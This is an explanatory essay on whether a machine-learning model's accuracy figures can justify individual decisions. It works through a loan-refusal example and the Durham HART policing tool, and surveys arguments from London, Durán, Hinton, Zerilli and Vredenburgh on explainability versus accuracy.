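# Accuracy in place of reasons: what a model's test results can and cannot say about one of its decisions

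## What an accuracy figure reports and why engineers often have nothing more to give

A machine-learning model is a program that scores or sorts new cases by a rule derived from old ones. A learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, works out the rule from thousands of examples with known outcomes, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay, or scans that did or did not show a tumour. Banks use such models to help decide who gets credit, hospitals to help read images, and police forces to estimate who will offend again. The people who build a model can usually state how often it is right, but they can often say much less about why it gave a particular person an unfavourable result.

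Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan. She asks why, and the bank truthfully replies that its model is 90% accurate. Her question could mean several things, and the reply fits the least likely of them.

The accuracy figure answers her question if she wanted to know how often the model is right. More probably she wanted a causal explanation of the refusal, an account of which entries in her file, passing through which parts of the model, led to it. Or she wanted a justifying reason, a consideration that makes the bank's decision right or at least permissible, whatever produced it. A human loan officer tends to give the cause and the justification together ("your income won't cover the repayments"), so it is easy to miss the difference.

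The causal explanation of a model's decision can easily differ from its justification. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, describe a credit model in Asia that used data such as app logins and cash-machine use. Having a personal loan but no credit card unexpectedly counted against applicants. That could be the correct causal explanation of a refusal, but it is a weak justification, at least until somebody can say why the combination should count against anyone. Conversely, an applicant may have hidden debts that would justify refusing her, while the model, which had no data on those debts, refused her because of something else.

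### The figures, on one example

Suppose the bank tests its model on 10,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 would default if they got a loan. The model refuses 1,200 people and approves 8,800.

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Approved | 400 | 8,400 | 8,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Overall accuracy is the share of test cases that the model gets right. Here it is right about 600 of the applicants it refuses and 8,400 of those it approves, a total of 9,000 out of 10,000, or 90%. Its mistakes are 600 false positives (false alarms), who are refused applicants who would have repaid, and 400 false negatives (misses), who are approved applicants who go on to default.

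The refused woman might object to the 90% on two grounds. Half of the 1,200 people in her position would have repaid. And because nine in ten applicants repay, a rule that refuses nobody is also right 9,000 times in 10,000. The model is still useful if a default costs the bank more than a repaid loan earns, because compared with lending to everyone, it prevents 600 defaults and turns away 600 good customers. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this difference in cost because it counts every mistake equally.

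Most models of this sort do not go straight to a yes or no. They first compute a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software compares it with a threshold. Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018), in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, point out that people may informally treat the score as a probability although it need not be one. Whether it merits that reading depends on its calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the bank's model is well calibrated, then 42% of all the applicants who score 0.42 default. (Writers on fairness also use "calibration" for a different property, that a "high risk" label is right equally often in different social groups.)

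Suppose the bank refuses everyone who scores 0.3 or more, and the woman scored 0.42. If the score is calibrated, she was more likely to repay than to default, but the bank may have had good commercial grounds for refusing her. A threshold of 0.3 is the break-even point for a lender that loses seven pounds on a default for every three it earns on a repaid loan, because 0.3 × 7 equals 0.7 × 3. If the bank raised the threshold to 0.5, its overall accuracy would rise above 90%, but more of its borrowers would default. So part of the answer to her question is a business decision that somebody at the bank made, and an engineer can state that part exactly.

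The police in Durham, in north-east England, made a similar choice for their Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). The tool forecasts whether a person under arrest will commit a serious offence in the next two years (high risk), a lesser one (moderate) or none (low), and custody officers treat the forecast as advice. Senior officers helped decide in advance that missing a future serious offender was the worse error. As a result, according to Scantamburlo and colleagues, the model makes roughly two errors on the side of caution for each dangerous one.

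Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A model that gives every applicant a score of 0.10 doesn't distinguish between them, yet it is perfectly calibrated on these 10,000 people and, if the bank lends to them all, 90% accurate. Even a calibrated score that does separate applicants doesn't settle which frequency is right for a single applicant, because each one belongs to many groups at once.

A working bank also cannot fill in this table, because it never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid. It therefore cannot count the 600 false positives, the figure that matters most to the woman, unless it lends to some applicants the model rejects. HART's data have the same gap. Scantamburlo and colleagues note that the records can cover only people whose later conduct someone could observe, which leaves out suspects who stayed in jail.

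### Where the rule comes from

People made predictions without explaining them long before computers. Prediction "requires no physics", write Hardt and Recht (2021), whose machine learning textbook, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, begins with a table that the astronomer Edmund Halley drew up in 1693. It lists how many people of each age were alive in the town of Breslau, including 445 people aged 40 and 436 aged 41. From those two rows, Halley could estimate a forty-year-old's chance of dying within the year at about 2% and price an annuity accordingly, without knowing what anyone in Breslau died of.

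Machine learning automates the search for the pattern. A simple example is the Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957. It multiplied each of the 400 pixel values in a 20-by-20 image by a coefficient, added up the results, and assigned the image to one class if the sum was positive and to the other if it was not. Each time it misclassified a training image, it shifted the coefficients slightly to correct the error. Rosenblatt designed this correction procedure but did not choose the resulting coefficients.

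A credit model comes about in much the same way. Engineers pick the inputs, such as income and missed payments, and the outcome to predict. They also pick a family of formulas, perhaps neural networks of a certain size or collections of decision trees. The learning algorithm then searches that family for parameter values that keep the total error on the training cases small. Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the borrowers' files, y₁, y₂ and so on for what became of their loans, and f for the formula with its parameters θ. The algorithm looks for the θ that makes this sum as small as it can:

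error(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + error(f(x₂; θ), y₂) + … + error(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)

Training adds up the model's errors over all the borrowers. A parameter ends up at 0.37 rather than 0.52 because 0.37 gave a lower total over, say, 100,000 of them. No engineer can defend that value as fair or sensible for one borrower, since nobody assessed it that way. The algorithm also does not distinguish inputs that cause defaults from inputs that merely correlate with them. Scantamburlo and colleagues describe a model's outputs as educated guesses or bets, which rest on whatever clues happened to correlate with the label.

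The way the parameters combine also makes it hard to isolate the effect of one input. In a short points table, each input adds a fixed number of points, so anyone can read off the effect of a missed payment. In most stronger models, the effect of one input depends on the others. A missed payment might add 0.20 to the score of someone with a two-year credit history and 0.02 to that of someone with a twenty-year one, and that difference might disappear for home-owners. One can therefore say how much the missed payment counted only after fixing everything else in the file. HART's 34 inputs form 561 pairs, and the model can also combine three or more inputs at once.

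HART is a random forest, a collection of decision trees, each of which the algorithm grew from a random part of the data. Each tree takes a suspect through a chain of questions (is the suspect under 25? how long since the last offence?) to a forecast. HART has 509 trees, each casts one vote, and the forecast with the most votes wins. An engineer at Durham could print out a suspect's route through all 509 trees, and every step would be legible. But the printout would contain 509 chains of questions with conflicting forecasts, plus a count of votes, and it is hard to see what a custody officer or a suspect could do with it.

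### Why the accuracy figure is always to hand

Since nobody wrote the rule, nobody can check it by reading it. Engineers instead hold back part of the data during training, run the finished model on it, and count the mistakes. According to Scantamburlo and colleagues, the count is a guide to future errors only if the test set is large enough and played no part in training, and future cases come from the same source in the same way. Without such a test, a developer has no grounds for releasing the model. Developers therefore routinely produce an accuracy figure, but explaining a single output is extra work that no stage of the process requires.

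An accuracy figure describes how a model performed on a particular test set, so the same model can have different, equally correct figures for different groups of people. HART's estimated accuracy was 68.5% on samples from the 2008 to 2012 arrests used to build it, and 62.8% on nearly 15,000 custody cases from 2013. Between those two sets, the share of people who went on to commit a serious offence whom HART had marked as high risk fell from 72.6% to 52.7%. Police Professional's *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* reports that, for people who came into custody between September 2016 and October 2017, the tool was right 53.8% of the time and the custody officers 52.2%.

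An accuracy figure also needs a baseline for comparison. Scantamburlo and colleagues calculate that random guessing in proportion to the actual outcomes would have been right 41% of the time on the 2013 cases. Answering "moderate" every time would have been right 48% of the time, because that was the share of moderate outcomes. HART's 62.8% is higher than both, but by less than a reader might assume from that figure alone.

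Even a correct percentage is easy to misdescribe. The press reported that HART's low-risk forecasts were accurate 98% of the time. In the 2013 cases, 78.6% of the people with a low-risk forecast committed no offence. The 98% was the share who committed no *serious* offence, which is much easier to predict correctly.

### What full access leaves in the dark

People who complain that a model is a black box may have different obstacles in mind. In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or state agency withholds its model to protect a trade secret or to stop people gaming it. The second is lack of technical training, since most people cannot read code or a table of coefficients. The third is scale. A model fitted to many inputs and examples combines many interacting quantities in a way that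 does not match human reasoning, which makes it opaque even to experts.

An engineer at the firm that built the model need not face secrecy and should have the necessary training, though an engineer at a bank that licenses its scores from a vendor may face secrecy. The model's scale is still an obstacle for everyone. Demands to "open the algorithm" sometimes disappoint because publication removes the secrecy but leaves readers with the same problem of scale the engineer already had.

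HART's developers have acknowledged in print that the model is hard to explain. Sheena Urwin of Durham Constabulary and Geoffrey Barnes of Cambridge, the two institutions that created the tool, co-wrote *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018). The paper reports that the model has over 4.2 million decision points, about 8,000 per tree, each depending on those before it. They were willing to see all of it published, but wrote that the details "would require a huge amount of time and effort to fully understand". They also found it increasingly difficult to explain to people outside computer science and statistics how such a model arrives at its forecasts. This is unusually candid for developers, and their model is small by present standards.

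Engineers can investigate a single output by changing one input and running the model again to see whether the result changes. They can also fit a simpler model around one case, or choose a readable model from the start. Scantamburlo and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that even a linear combination of inputs cannot give a citizen a plain explanation, because one with six inputs and round numbers can. But a large model's output does not come with an explanation that a person can follow. Engineers need a further method to produce one, and somebody then has to check that it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model did.

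On this evidence, accuracy may be the only thing about the model that the engineers have measured, so the bank's reply to the refused woman is not necessarily evasive.

### What developers do in practice

How often are developers really in this position? No one seems to have counted, but there are interview studies and, lately, an experiment.

The early interviews are now several years old. In *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (2018), Veale, Van Kleek and Binns interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning for public bodies in five OECD countries. They found a disconnect between the institutional constraints these people worked under and the problems that research on transparent and fair models addressed. They saw a need for, among other things, usable transparency tools for managers and for officials who deal with the public. *Explainable Machine Learning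 in Deployment* (2019) draws on two sets of interviews. One consisted of about twenty hour-long conversations with technology and finance teams that did not use explanation tools. The other covered how organisations had used such tools.

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, which has become standard paperwork in the field. It is a short document that accompanies a trained model and describes its intended use, its data and how well it performs. Their main concern was that one overall figure can hide a model that works well for men and badly for women, or well on light skin and badly on dark, so the card breaks the results down by group and by combinations of groups. This breakdown is more informative than a single figure such as 90%, but it still describes groups. The card has no place for the reasons behind a single output, and could hardly have one, since developers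 write it before the model is used to make decisions about people.

In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) studied what developers do when explicitly asked for more than an accuracy figure. Their 194 participants were students on a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning, and 63% had already done data science in a job, an internship or a research post. They were asked to explain a device that grades photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Each participant wrote one explanation of the device as a whole and one of a single diagnosis, under a written policy that required plain language. Some got a one-sentence policy and some a detailed one. Only the detailed version required evidence that the model works accurately, yet participants in every group tended to report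 its accuracy. Nahar and colleagues infer that people largely wrote what they understood and found intuitive.

To explain the single diagnosis, 98% of the participants in the first experiment supplied a picture with some pixels or regions marked, which off-the-shelf software produces. Almost half of the individual explanations did not say what the marked areas meant. One participant printed the raw numbers for the top row of pixels. The researchers judged that readers without training in machine learning could not understand 88% of all the solutions, and this hardly improved when they enforced the policy through grades in a second experiment. The researchers did not test the solutions on nurses or patients, and the participants were students with about eight hours for the task, not developers at a medical-device company. With those reservations, it seems that developers who have explanation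 software still fall back on the accuracy figure and on output that only their colleagues can read.

One of the better handouts in the study told the patient in plain words that the scan showed a serious form of the disease, what that form does to the eye, and that they should see a specialist urgently, but not why the model had graded the photograph as it did. Clinicians who spoke to the researchers wanted handouts with even less in them than the good ones, and would have dropped the marked-up image. A patient who is about to see a doctor can perhaps do without a causal explanation of a screening result, but a refused borrower has no second examination coming.

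Evite and colleagues interviewed twenty finance professionals between April and November 2025. They recruited through their own network and the sample leans towards Europe, so the study can't show how common these views or practices are. The interviewees treated accuracy and regulatory compliance as preconditions, and saw a system that lacked either as a liability, however transparent it was. Several used SHAP, a method that explains a prediction by dividing it into contributions from each input. One recalled showing the resulting charts to the business side of a bank, whose staff couldn't understand them because they were used to the coefficients of simpler statistical models. The team had to translate the charts into words by hand. So the barrier of technical training that Burrell describes can also exist within an institution, between the engineers and the colleagues who have to deal with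 the customer.

Not all engineers work with opaque models. Evite and colleagues note that scorecards and decision trees remain common in regulated credit because auditors can follow them. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, includes a survey of 43 researchers and practitioners. Eighteen used models that are readable by design. Nine of them used only such models, and the other 34 respondents used after-the-fact explanations. Because everyone in the sample used at least one of the two, the survey cannot show how many teams use neither.

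Whether a team prepares an explanation seems to depend a good deal on who will ask for one. A consultant who certifies AI systems told Evite and colleagues that a financial firm would not get approval without explainability. Another interviewee worked in a market where regulators neither encourage nor forbid automated decisions. This person thought regulators in a more mature market would want to know how the model works, but said that for now, "I don't really get the questions."

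## The case that tested accuracy is enough

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that good test results are enough to justify relying on a model. On their view, users need good evidence that the model works, preferably better than the alternatives, and an account of its inner workings adds little to that evidence. Most of them are concerned with medicine. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. They name Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University who set out his argument in 2019, as the figurehead of the camp that puts accuracy first.

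### London's argument from medicine

London starts with why we expect experts to explain themselves. Structural engineers can say why a bridge will hold because they understand almost everything that affects whether it will. London's first premise is that medicine mostly lacks this kind of understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and are still uncertain why it helps.

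The second premise is that medical theories are often less secure than trial results. Drug companies pick candidates that should work in theory, yet roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved for any use, and half of those that reach the last phase of testing fail there. A randomised trial can establish that a treatment helps even if the theory behind it is wrong.

London then argues that a plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. In one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. More of them developed cancer and died than in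 the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

An opaque model therefore resembles much of existing medical practice. When a doctor adjusts a treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses, she often relies on associations from experience that her colleagues cannot inspect. Researchers can at least run a model on thousands of cases and count its mistakes. London concludes that less accurate models put patients at risk, and that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of a benefit that makes up for that risk.

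Suppose a hospital screens a group of people, 1,000 of whom have cancer. An opaque model finds 900 of them and a readable one finds 850. If the hospital picks the readable model, 50 more people go home with an undetected cancer, and someone should be able to say how those people benefited from that choice.

The example assumes that making a model readable reduces its accuracy. Blackman and Veerapen defend this assumption by arguing that explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them can at most equal the best model overall. That is true of the best models that could exist, but a hospital has to choose among models that people have built with limited data. Whether the readable one is less accurate has to be tested case by case.

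London's conclusion also comes with conditions that people who quote it tend to leave out. He wants regulators to limit each model to a named task, much as they license a drug for particular illnesses. A model that correctly predicts which pneumonia patients will die under current care, for instance, may be a bad guide to who needs that care. Developers should test the model on several data sets that reflect the variety of places where it will be used, and look for circumstances in which it becomes inaccurate. Before doctors use it routinely, a prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the decision, should compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients. Somebody has to keep auditing it afterwards, because patients and medical practices change.

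The bank's 90% meets almost none of these conditions. It comes from one test set, and the model was not compared with a loan officer or another model. The Durham police tool was at least compared with custody officers, but its lead of less than two percentage points would persuade few people to give up explanations.

### What doctors do with an output they cannot interpret

An accurate diagnostic model can help patients only if doctors take its output into account when deciding what to do. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, think London's argument overlooks this. They point to research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. The tendency is most common among experts in the relevant field, people who have seen the algorithm make even a minor mistake, and users who find it opaque.

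In the screening example, suppose doctors act on 80% of the opaque model's correct alerts and 90% of the readable model's. The opaque model then leads to treatment for 720 patients and the readable one for 765. With these invented figures, the opaque model leads to more patients being treated only if doctors act on more than 85% of its correct alerts. Hatherley and colleagues claim that a more accurate model can lead to fewer patients being treated, not that it usually does, and that nobody can tell from the accuracy figures alone whether it will. They conclude that a blanket preference for the most accurate model may be a lethal prejudice too.

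They also question whether doctors always want maximum accuracy. In one study they cite, some pathologists wanted the software to be as accurate as possible, whatever its user did. Others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then judge themselves. Knowing why the software had marked an area could be more useful to the second group than a few more points of accuracy.

London would probably answer that his conditions already account for how doctors respond to a system, because a prospective trial measures what happens to patients after their doctors have followed the system's advice, ignored it or misread it. So it seems unfair of Hatherley and colleagues to say that he assumes a necessary link between accuracy and better health. He could add that when doctors reject a system that would help their patients, the remedy is to train the doctors. Hatherley and colleagues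 anticipate this, and reply that even a prejudice, if enough doctors share it, gives designers a reason to build something doctors will use.

Explanations also may not lead doctors to use a model well. Blackman and Veerapen cite recent findings that clinicians struggle to tell a model's accurate predictions from its inaccurate ones, which casts doubt on whether an explanation will help them catch its errors. If an explanation makes doctors more willing to follow the model, it could also make them more likely to follow it when it is wrong.

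Hatherley and colleagues are right that a test on stored scans cannot settle any of this. In 2022 they wrote that there was little evidence that even the most accurate systems benefited patients. There is now better evidence for at least one use. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which included about 106,000 women and published fuller results in 2025, radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening. Finding more cancers does not necessarily prevent deaths, but this result is much closer to what London asked for than an accuracy figure is.

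People who accept London's view of treatment may still want explanations for research. According to the editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare*, Pierce and colleagues hold that accuracy is enough to justify decisions in day-to-day practice, and that the most compelling reason to seek a causal explanation is that it may improve the care of future patients.

### Reliability as a justification

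London's argument is about medicine, but philosophers of science have a more general theory, reliabilism, that supports a similar conclusion. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. The philosopher Alvin Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. A good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely if the machine is reliable, but not if a bad machine got lucky.

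*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applied the idea to computer simulations, which run through far more steps than a person could check, and called the result computational reliabilism. On this view, if a reliable simulation leads a person to believe a statement about its results, that belief is justified, even if the person has not followed the computation.

Everything then depends on what shows that m is reliable. Ordinary reliabilism does not require the believer to know that a process is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter, and hold that a researcher who thinks a checking method shows reliability must give reasons for trusting that method. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. They name four sources of reliability:

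| Indicator | What it asks of a developer |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Show that the program correctly computes the model its designers specified, and that its results match observations of the world |
| Robustness analysis | Build several models with different structures, and see whether they agree |
| History of successes and failures | Choose techniques with a good record on similar problems, and avoid known mistakes |
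| Expert knowledge | Have people who know the subject approve the assumptions and say what range of results is plausible |

Durán and Formanek's example of robustness analysis is a comparison of two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One tracked individual people, and the other moved groups of people between regions on a grid. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second had 5% to 10% more of the population falling ill. Researchers therefore had better grounds to believe the predicted timing than the predicted size. Durán and Formanek consider validation a stronger indicator than expert opinion in most cases, but they offer no way to measure how much each adds.

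Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extended the theory to medical AI. Their example is an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the system is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right, even though none of them can follow the calculation. Durán and Jongsma doubt that software which explains the system would help much, because somebody would then have to show that the explanation was correct. Yet they also list transparency as a further indicator, and call it necessary but not sufficient for establishing reliability.

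Durán and Jongsma limit their conclusion to belief. Suppose a reliable algorithm reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups accept the forecast and put safety first. On this account, a justified decision requires reliability, but somebody still has to weigh the risks and ask what the patient or the family wants. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap between justified belief and justified action in a reply to the paper, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, and still see reasons for fear. The bank is in the same position as the doctors when it sets its threshold. A well-tested score may justify its belief that the woman's risk of default is 42%, but that belief alone does not justify refusing her.

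*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extended the theory to machine learning and sorted the indicators into three types. The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy, error rates and the handling of data. The second is whether the model fits the scientific knowledge of its subject, and the third is whether it survives testing, replication and debate by others.

Durán uses a notorious example to show why the first type is not enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure called AUC. Durán reads this as 95% of faces correctly sorted, but it means that, given a random photograph from each group, the network scores the criminal's higher about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random and retrained the network, its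 accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently not just memorised the pictures. Durán still denies that the network's output could justify anyone in believing that a man is a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, which the network did not take into account.

So computational reliabilism only partly supports the bank's reply. Under this view, the bank can be justified in trusting a model that nobody understands. But the 90% figure would be one item under the first type of indicator, and the bank would still have to show why the model's inputs should predict default and that outsiders have been able to check the bank's claims.

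The theory also leaves open which cases a process has to be reliable for. Durán accepts that a model may be only locally reliable, and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, its recommendations matched local doctors' best judgement in only a fraction of cases. A bank's model could likewise be reliable over all applicants but unreliable for those with short credit histories, and the theory does not specify which of these facts should determine what the bank may believe about one of those people.

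The theory can also accommodate Hatherley and colleagues' doctors. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity, the ability of a person and an AI system to do better together than either does alone, as one more indicator of reliability. The process being tested is then the doctor and the model together, which seems right because together they produce the decision.

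### Hinton's surgeon and the doubts about a general demand

In February 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the case for accuracy to the public with a hypothetical choice. He asked people to imagine having cancer and choosing between an AI surgeon that cannot explain how it works but cures 90% of its patients and a human surgeon who cures 80%. He then asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

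It is hard to say yes, since ten more patients in every hundred would die under a ban. But the example is persuasive largely because of what Hinton stipulates. He gives cure rates, which measure what happens to patients, rather than accuracy on a test set. We have to assume that the two surgeons treat similar patients, because if the human takes the harder cases, her 80% may be the better record. The patient also makes the choice herself, and the operation is meant to achieve what she wants. Someone who opposes a ban can still think that a patient whose operation goes wrong deserves to know why.

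The philosopher Maya Krishnan attacked the general demand for explanation in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argued that words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms. She also thought that people who ask for interpretability usually want something else, such as assurance that a model does not discriminate. They could often pursue that aim directly, for instance by comparing the model's results across groups, without understanding how it works.

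Scott Robbins argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019) that the need for an explanation depends on what a decision does to people, regardless of whether a machine or a person makes it. He therefore rejects a rule that every algorithm must be explainable, but accepts that some decisions call for reasons. The catch is that we can judge whether an explanation of those decisions is acceptable only if we know which considerations may properly count. If we know them, Robbins argues, we could write them into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

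The argument for the catch seems too hasty. A bank can know that income and existing debts are proper considerations without knowing how much weight each deserves, and machine learning may be a good way to find the weights. In any case, Robbins gives the bank little support for relying on accuracy alone, since a refused loan is plausibly the kind of decision that calls for reasons.

### Whether people explain themselves any better

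Defenders of opaque models often reply that people are opaque too. In 2019 John Zerilli and three colleagues asked whether critics were applying a double standard. They argued that people are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards, and that these reasons hide how little of a human decision anyone can inspect. They saw no good reason to demand far more of a machine if we accept such explanations from a judge or a doctor.

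The psychological evidence for this is strong, at least for small choices. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 people picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of people chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked.

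In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In some rounds the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps immediately, or 26% counting those who said later that they had suspected something. Some justified their choice by features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. In 2012 the same group secretly reversed people's answers to a survey of moral opinions. This time 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and they often argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said minutes before.

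Choosing between identical stockings differs greatly from deciding on a loan, because a loan officer works from a file and a written policy and may have to defend her decision to a manager. Still, the experiments show that people can sincerely and fluently give a reason that did not cause their choice, so it would be unwise to assume that the officer's explanation gives the actual cause of her decision.

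The loan officer's stated reason can still serve as a justification, even if something else moved her to refuse. If she says that the applicant's income will not cover the repayments, the applicant can produce payslips to show that it will. The double-standard argument therefore weakens the demand that a machine give a causal explanation of each output, but it does much less to weaken the demand that somebody justify the decision.

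Blackman and Veerapen find a double standard in arguments about consent as well. Doctors sometimes diagnose an illness with no known cause (an idiopathic illness), or reach a diagnosis by ruling everything else out. Hardly anyone thinks that such patients cannot give informed consent to treatment. They argue that a diagnosis a doctor reaches with the help of an opaque model is no more of an obstacle to consent, if the doctor can explain what she proposes to do about it.

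In *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied to Zerilli and colleagues that we should sometimes hold algorithms to a higher standard than people. One of their main examples is automated transport. When a human driver misjudges a junction, an inquiry can usually establish only what the driver saw and intended. When a self-driving car does so, investigators can rerun the software on the recorded data and vary the scene. They also have a stronger reason to investigate, because every car with that software may make the same mistake. Similarly, an applicant rejected by one loan officer can try another branch, where the officer will have different blind spots, but a single model turns down the same sort of applicant everywhere the bank uses it.

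### From diagnosis to entitlement

London's comparison with the alternatives carries over to loans quite well. The bank's model refuses 600 people who would have repaid. If a readable model or human loan officers refused 700 such people, 100 more people would lose a loan for the sake of better explanations. They would have a grievance too, and anyone who wants the bank to give up its opaque model has to justify the extra refusals to them.

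In *“Just” accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) object to London that accuracy may not be enough when the person who bears a decision is not the one who gains from its accuracy. Their example is the allocation of donated livers. Most countries have long ranked patients by a score that combines three blood measurements to predict who will die soonest without a transplant. The United Kingdom has moved to a system that uses 28 variables about donor and recipient, and people can still read the weight given to each. Neural networks could better predict which patient will benefit most from a given liver, but their users cannot see how much each variable counted.

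More accurate matching means that each liver does more good, which is a serious moral consideration. But a patient who is passed over doesn't receive that benefit, and she may die without learning whether something irrelevant, such as where she lives, affected her place through its links with other variables. Rueda and colleagues therefore accept the use of opaque models more readily for setting the order of treatment when everyone will eventually be treated than for deciding who goes without.

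Ordinary people may be more willing to trade explanation for accuracy than this suggests. Rueda and colleagues themselves report a study with citizens' juries in which most jurors preferred accuracy in matching kidneys for transplant, but tended to put explanation first in other areas, such as criminal justice. Perhaps they saw a transplant system as working for all the patients on the list, which is not how defendants see courts or applicants see banks.

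Testing is also harder outside medicine. To run the prospective trial that London asks for, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the people its model rejects. Some entitlement decisions have no later outcome to check against. Whether a claimant qualifies for a disability benefit depends on how officials ought to apply a rule to her circumstances. If developers train and test a model on past rulings, its accuracy is how often it agrees with earlier officials, including when they were wrong.

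Finally, most of the medical argument assumes that a doctor makes the final decision. Blackman and Veerapen defend opaque models as one source of advice among several, which a doctor can weigh against other evidence and overrule. They find the case against opaque models compelling when the models act on their own. A bank uses its model this way if its software automatically refuses everyone who scores 0.3 or more.

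## The case that the person affected is owed reasons

The woman whose loan application the software rejected could accept that the bank tested its model honestly, and even that no loan officer would do better, and still think the bank owes her a reason. Philosophers have defended this view on several grounds. They disagree about what the bank should give her, and a higher accuracy figure would do more to answer some of their arguments than others.

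### Reasons as something to act on

The best-known argument comes from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022). It begins with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the police arrest without telling him the charge. He cannot contest the accusation, and could not have avoided it by behaving differently, because he does not know the rules. Vredenburgh's real-life example is Washington, D.C., which introduced a model called IMPACT in 2009 to identify weak teachers. The city fired some teachers partly because of their scores, and they could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify "evaluating people by a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

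Vredenburgh thinks that Josef K. and the teachers lack *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent their interests to the people who decide about them and to pursue those interests within an institution. It includes having a say in the rules, planning ahead to meet them, and getting a mistaken or unfair decision corrected. Correction and planning depend on each other. It makes little sense to spend two years building a credit record if an error in it might get the application rejected and nobody would ever find out.

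She thinks only some decision-makers owe an explanation. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she treats a right as a limit on what others may do. A right must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose no burden that someone could reasonably refuse to bear. She thinks the interest in self-advocacy is weighty enough when people deal with hierarchical institutions they cannot realistically avoid. These include private firms that distribute goods important to justice, so a bank probably qualifies wherever people need credit to lead an ordinary life.

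A more accurate model would help some of these applicants. If the bank halved its errors and reached 95% accuracy, it would turn away 300 people who would have repaid, down from 600. But those 300 still couldn't identify what went wrong in their own cases, and no applicant would know what to do differently next year.

Vredenburgh asks for a general explanation, not the causal history of a single decision. To contest a decision or argue about a rule, people need an outline of the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, they need the rule and general facts about causes, such as what tends to make borrowers repay. People who find this information hard to use could get free help from experts.

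Her example is Robodebt, the Australian government's automated search for overpaid welfare benefits, which spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in six months of seasonal work, then claimed benefits for six months with no income. The system would count 1,000 dollars of income in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, and calculate that she owed the government money. Anyone with an irregular income can spot the mistake from a description of the general method, without seeing their own calculation.

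However, Robodebt used simple arithmetic that officials had chosen, whereas the bank's rule came out of training. For complex models, Vredenburgh suggests fitting a simpler set of rules that reproduces most of the model's outputs. The institution can then decide with the complex model and explain with the simple one. This is hard to reconcile with her requirement that explanations be true. If the simple rules agree with the model on 95 applicants in 100, the other five get an explanation based on rules that would have produced the opposite decision. Those five may well be people with unusual files, who have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

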